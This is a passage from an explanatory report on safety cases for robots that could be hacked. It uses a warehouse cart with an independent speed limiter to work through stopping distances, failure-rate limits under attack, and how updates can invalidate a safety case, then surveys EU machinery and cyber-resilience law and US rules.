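before it is down to 0.3 metres per second. This takes 1.9 seconds in all, during which a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 metres per second covers about 3 metres. The scanner therefore has to detect people at least 5.4 metres away.

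But in a warehouse, someone can step out from behind a shelf 1 metre in front of the cart. The cart would still be moving at about 1.7 metres per second when it hit them. So the claim fails even if the limiter, the isolation and the brakes all work perfectly.

The manufacturer could make the cart slow down at blind corners, but then the limiter has to detect when the cart is near one. If it gets the cart's position from the main computer, an attacker can give it a false one. The limiter would need its own way to detect corners, such as a sensor that reads markers in the floor, and the manufacturer would need evidence that nobody can easily move or cover the markers.

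### Which simplifications shorten the argument?

If the limiter holds the cart to 0.3 metres per second everywhere, the claim no longer depends on detecting people. The manufacturer can leave the scanner, the 5.4-metre calculation and the blind corners out of its argument, and only has to show that the limiter measures the wheels' speed correctly. But a 60-metre trip then takes 200 seconds instead of 30. Fencing off the carts' area would allow the higher speed, but people could no longer work among the carts.

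Removing functions from the main computer doesn't shorten this argument, because one of its premises is that an attacker controls that computer. A cart without a chatbot or an internet connection would need the same four claims and the same evidence. Removing those features could still make it harder for an attacker to halt the cart or spy through its camera, but the argument doesn't cover those harms.

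The safety case for a cart without a limiter has to cover every program that can affect the motors, including much of Linux, so each program the manufacturer removes or isolates shortens the case. A separate limiter therefore makes it less important to simplify everything else, at least for this one claim.

The limiter itself should still be simple. If nobody can update it remotely, the maker doesn't need to include evidence about signatures, keys or update servers in the safety case. Limiting the wheels' speed isn't enough if the cart also has an arm, because the arm can hit someone while the cart is standing still.

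Simpler software doesn't change the part of the argument that is about physics. Brakes still wear out and wheels still slip. Even at 0.3 metres per second, the cart could pin someone against a wall and keep pushing. To rule that out, the manufacturer would need a separate claim about force, and might need a bumper that cuts power to the motors on contact.

### Why failure rates don't cover attacks

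Engineers normally rate a safety component by how often it fails dangerously. ISO 13849, a widely used standard for machine controls, has five performance levels. At level d, the second highest, a dangerous failure occurs on average once every 1 million to 10 million hours.

Suppose the limiter fails once in 10 million hours, and a daily self-test finds the fault after 12 hours on average. Suppose also that an unhacked main computer mistakenly commands excessive speed once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it does so during those 12 hours is 0.12%, so the two faults coincide about once in 8.3 billion hours. Across 1,000 carts that each run 5,000 hours a year, that is about once in 1,700 years.

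A hacked main computer can keep sending unsafe commands until the limiter fails, rather than sending them at random. The carts therefore become dangerous once in 10 million hours, or once every two years for the same fleet. The first calculation assumed the main computer would behave normally, which no longer holds when an attacker controls it.

The second calculation is still useful because it assumes the main computer will be hacked. Unlike the break-even calculation for simpler fleets, it doesn't require an estimate of the yearly chance of an attack.

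But the second calculation covers only random faults in the limiter. If some unusual message makes the limiter fail, it could still run for 10 million hours without trouble because nobody has sent that message. Once an attacker discovers that message, almost every attempt will make the limiter fail, on all 1,000 carts, even though the limiter hasn't changed.

To show that a robot stays safe under deliberate attack, a maker has to show what an attacker can reach and what they could do there. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and strong motivation. These levels make a maker's claim more precise, but they aren't probabilities, so engineers can't multiply them by a failure rate to get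 a single figure for risk.

### How an update can invalidate the case

The evidence in a safety case applies to one configuration. The cart's case still holds after an update to its route-planning software, because the argument doesn't rely on the main computer. But suppose an update allows a heavier load, and the full cart weighs 300 kg instead of 200. With the same braking force, it slows a third less quickly, and the scanner has to detect people 7.7 metres away instead of 5.4. The case no longer holds, even though the limiter's code is the same. A manufacturer therefore has to check every update, not only those to the safety software, against each claim it could affect.

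The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is one of two European laws that determine when a change to a product requires a new official assessment. It covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. Under the act, a security fix that only reduces risk is not a "substantial modification", even if it alters some functions. A new feature can be one, because new features typically give attackers more ways in. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary of draft guidance from March 2026, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, and whoever makes or commissions the change becomes its manufacturer. Adding a chatbot to a robot could therefore require a new assessment, while removing one to close a security hole normally would not.

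The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines "substantial modification" more narrowly. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. If a company altered its carts to carry more, the change could meet this definition and the company could take on the manufacturer's duties. An upgrade planned by the manufacturer would not meet the definition, even if it invalidated the braking tests.

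The regulation will also help people who maintain a safety case. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years. An inspector could then compare a cart's software with the version described in the safety case.

### What European law requires

In early December 2026, only the first of these four sets of requirements applies.

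| Requirements | Date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main obligations | 11 December 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to delay the machinery cybersecurity rules until December 2027, so that they would start together with the Cyber Resilience Act and companies would not have to go through two rounds of compliance. The date has not moved. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 in August, after the EU had amended the regulation's treatment of AI. Some announcements, including Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*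 (2026) in October, give 14 January, which was the date before an official correction.

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after someone has given the stop command. If Makris is right that an intruder can cancel the emergency stop on Yarbo's mowers, that design would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

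Many robots fall outside the regulation. It excludes cars, aircraft, machinery designed specifically for military or police use, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules cover products already on the market as well as new ones. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more details within 72, and it must also tell affected users. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, such as UniBLEed, doesn't trigger these duties.

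From December 2027, manufacturers also won't be allowed to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they will have to give people an address for reporting new ones. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports, and refusing them would then be illegal for any product the act covers. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. A company that sells a factory robot built to last 12 years therefore can't automatically stop after five.

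The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers cybersecurity and leaves the physical dangers of a breach largely to other laws. Robots that count as machinery must comply with both sets of rules. In July 2026, the European Commission announced guidance on support periods and substantial modifications, but it isn't binding (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

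### Do the rules reward simplicity?

Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must first try to eliminate hazards through design, and add protective devices only for the risks that remain. Using a slower cart or a weaker motor fits this order well. An autonomous mobile machine can also operate inside a protected enclosure instead of detecting people, if the risk assessment supports it.

The regulation also makes some simple safety components easier to approve. A component with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function always needs an outside assessment. A manufacturer can do its own assessment of a conventional logic unit, such as the cart's limiter, if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) reads the outside-assessment rule as covering any machine learning in a safety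 function. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the rule covers a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces. IEC 62443 calls for systems that let owners prohibit unnecessary functions and network services. ISO 10218:2025, the two-part standard for industrial robots and the work cells around them, covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. It also divides robots into two classes, with easier functional-safety requirements for small, slow and weak ones. The IEC and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

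Other rules can require a connection. Where relevant, the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely, and a machine may not operate while that function is inactive. A cart with no remote link might therefore be illegal, even if it were harder to hack. But the only commands the regulation lets the supervisor send are to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.

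### Do the rules require safety after a break-in?

The closest European requirement, which also concerns this remote link, is that an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when it receives remote orders. An intruder at the control centre therefore shouldn't be able to make a cart ignore a person in its path. But the regulation has no similar rule for an intruder who controls the cart's main computer.

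The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect their essential functions "also after an incident", if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this applies. But the act focuses on keeping functions available, and a cart that keeps moving after an attack isn't necessarily safe. IEC 62443 goes further by requiring industrial systems to be able to set their outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. On the cart, this could mean applying the brakes. It would do little against an intruder who lets the cart work normally until someone is in front of it.

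A regulator could argue that researchers have taken over so many robots that a hacked main computer is now "reasonably foreseeable", and that every dangerous robot therefore needs a separate limiter or something equivalent. A manufacturer could reply that it has protected its main computer well enough to make a break-in unlikely. The wording allows both readings. The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment but not a safety case, so a manufacturer could comply without stating what its robot would do if the protection failed. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case.

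The rules for AI in safety functions are also incomplete. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this gap with the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. The article is right about the delay but understates the rules that remain. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the Machinery Regulation already requires software-based safety systems to record data about their decisions and keep it for a year. But only national authorities can request this data, so the forklift driver still couldn't see it.

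### American limits on foreign machines

The main recent US measures concern where a machine or its parts come from. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule against connected cars with certain software or hardware from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with software in model year 2027. In September 2025, it began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, an investigation that can lead to tariffs. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment that cannot receive new authorisations, but later exempted some.

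Some rules also cover design, but they are narrower. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, and a unique password for each device is one way to comply. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices, including many surgical robots, have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities when they apply for approval.

Restrictions on Chinese companies would not have prevented the flaw in the cloud service of SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company. Restrictions based on a manufacturer's country do address a danger that ordinary security requirements miss, because a manufacturer can sign a harmful update with its own genuine key, and its government may be able to force it to. In the example, such an update could take over the cart's main computer but not a limiter that nobody can update remotely. The buyer would still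 have to trust that the manufacturer had built the limiter as the safety case described, or take a cart apart to check.
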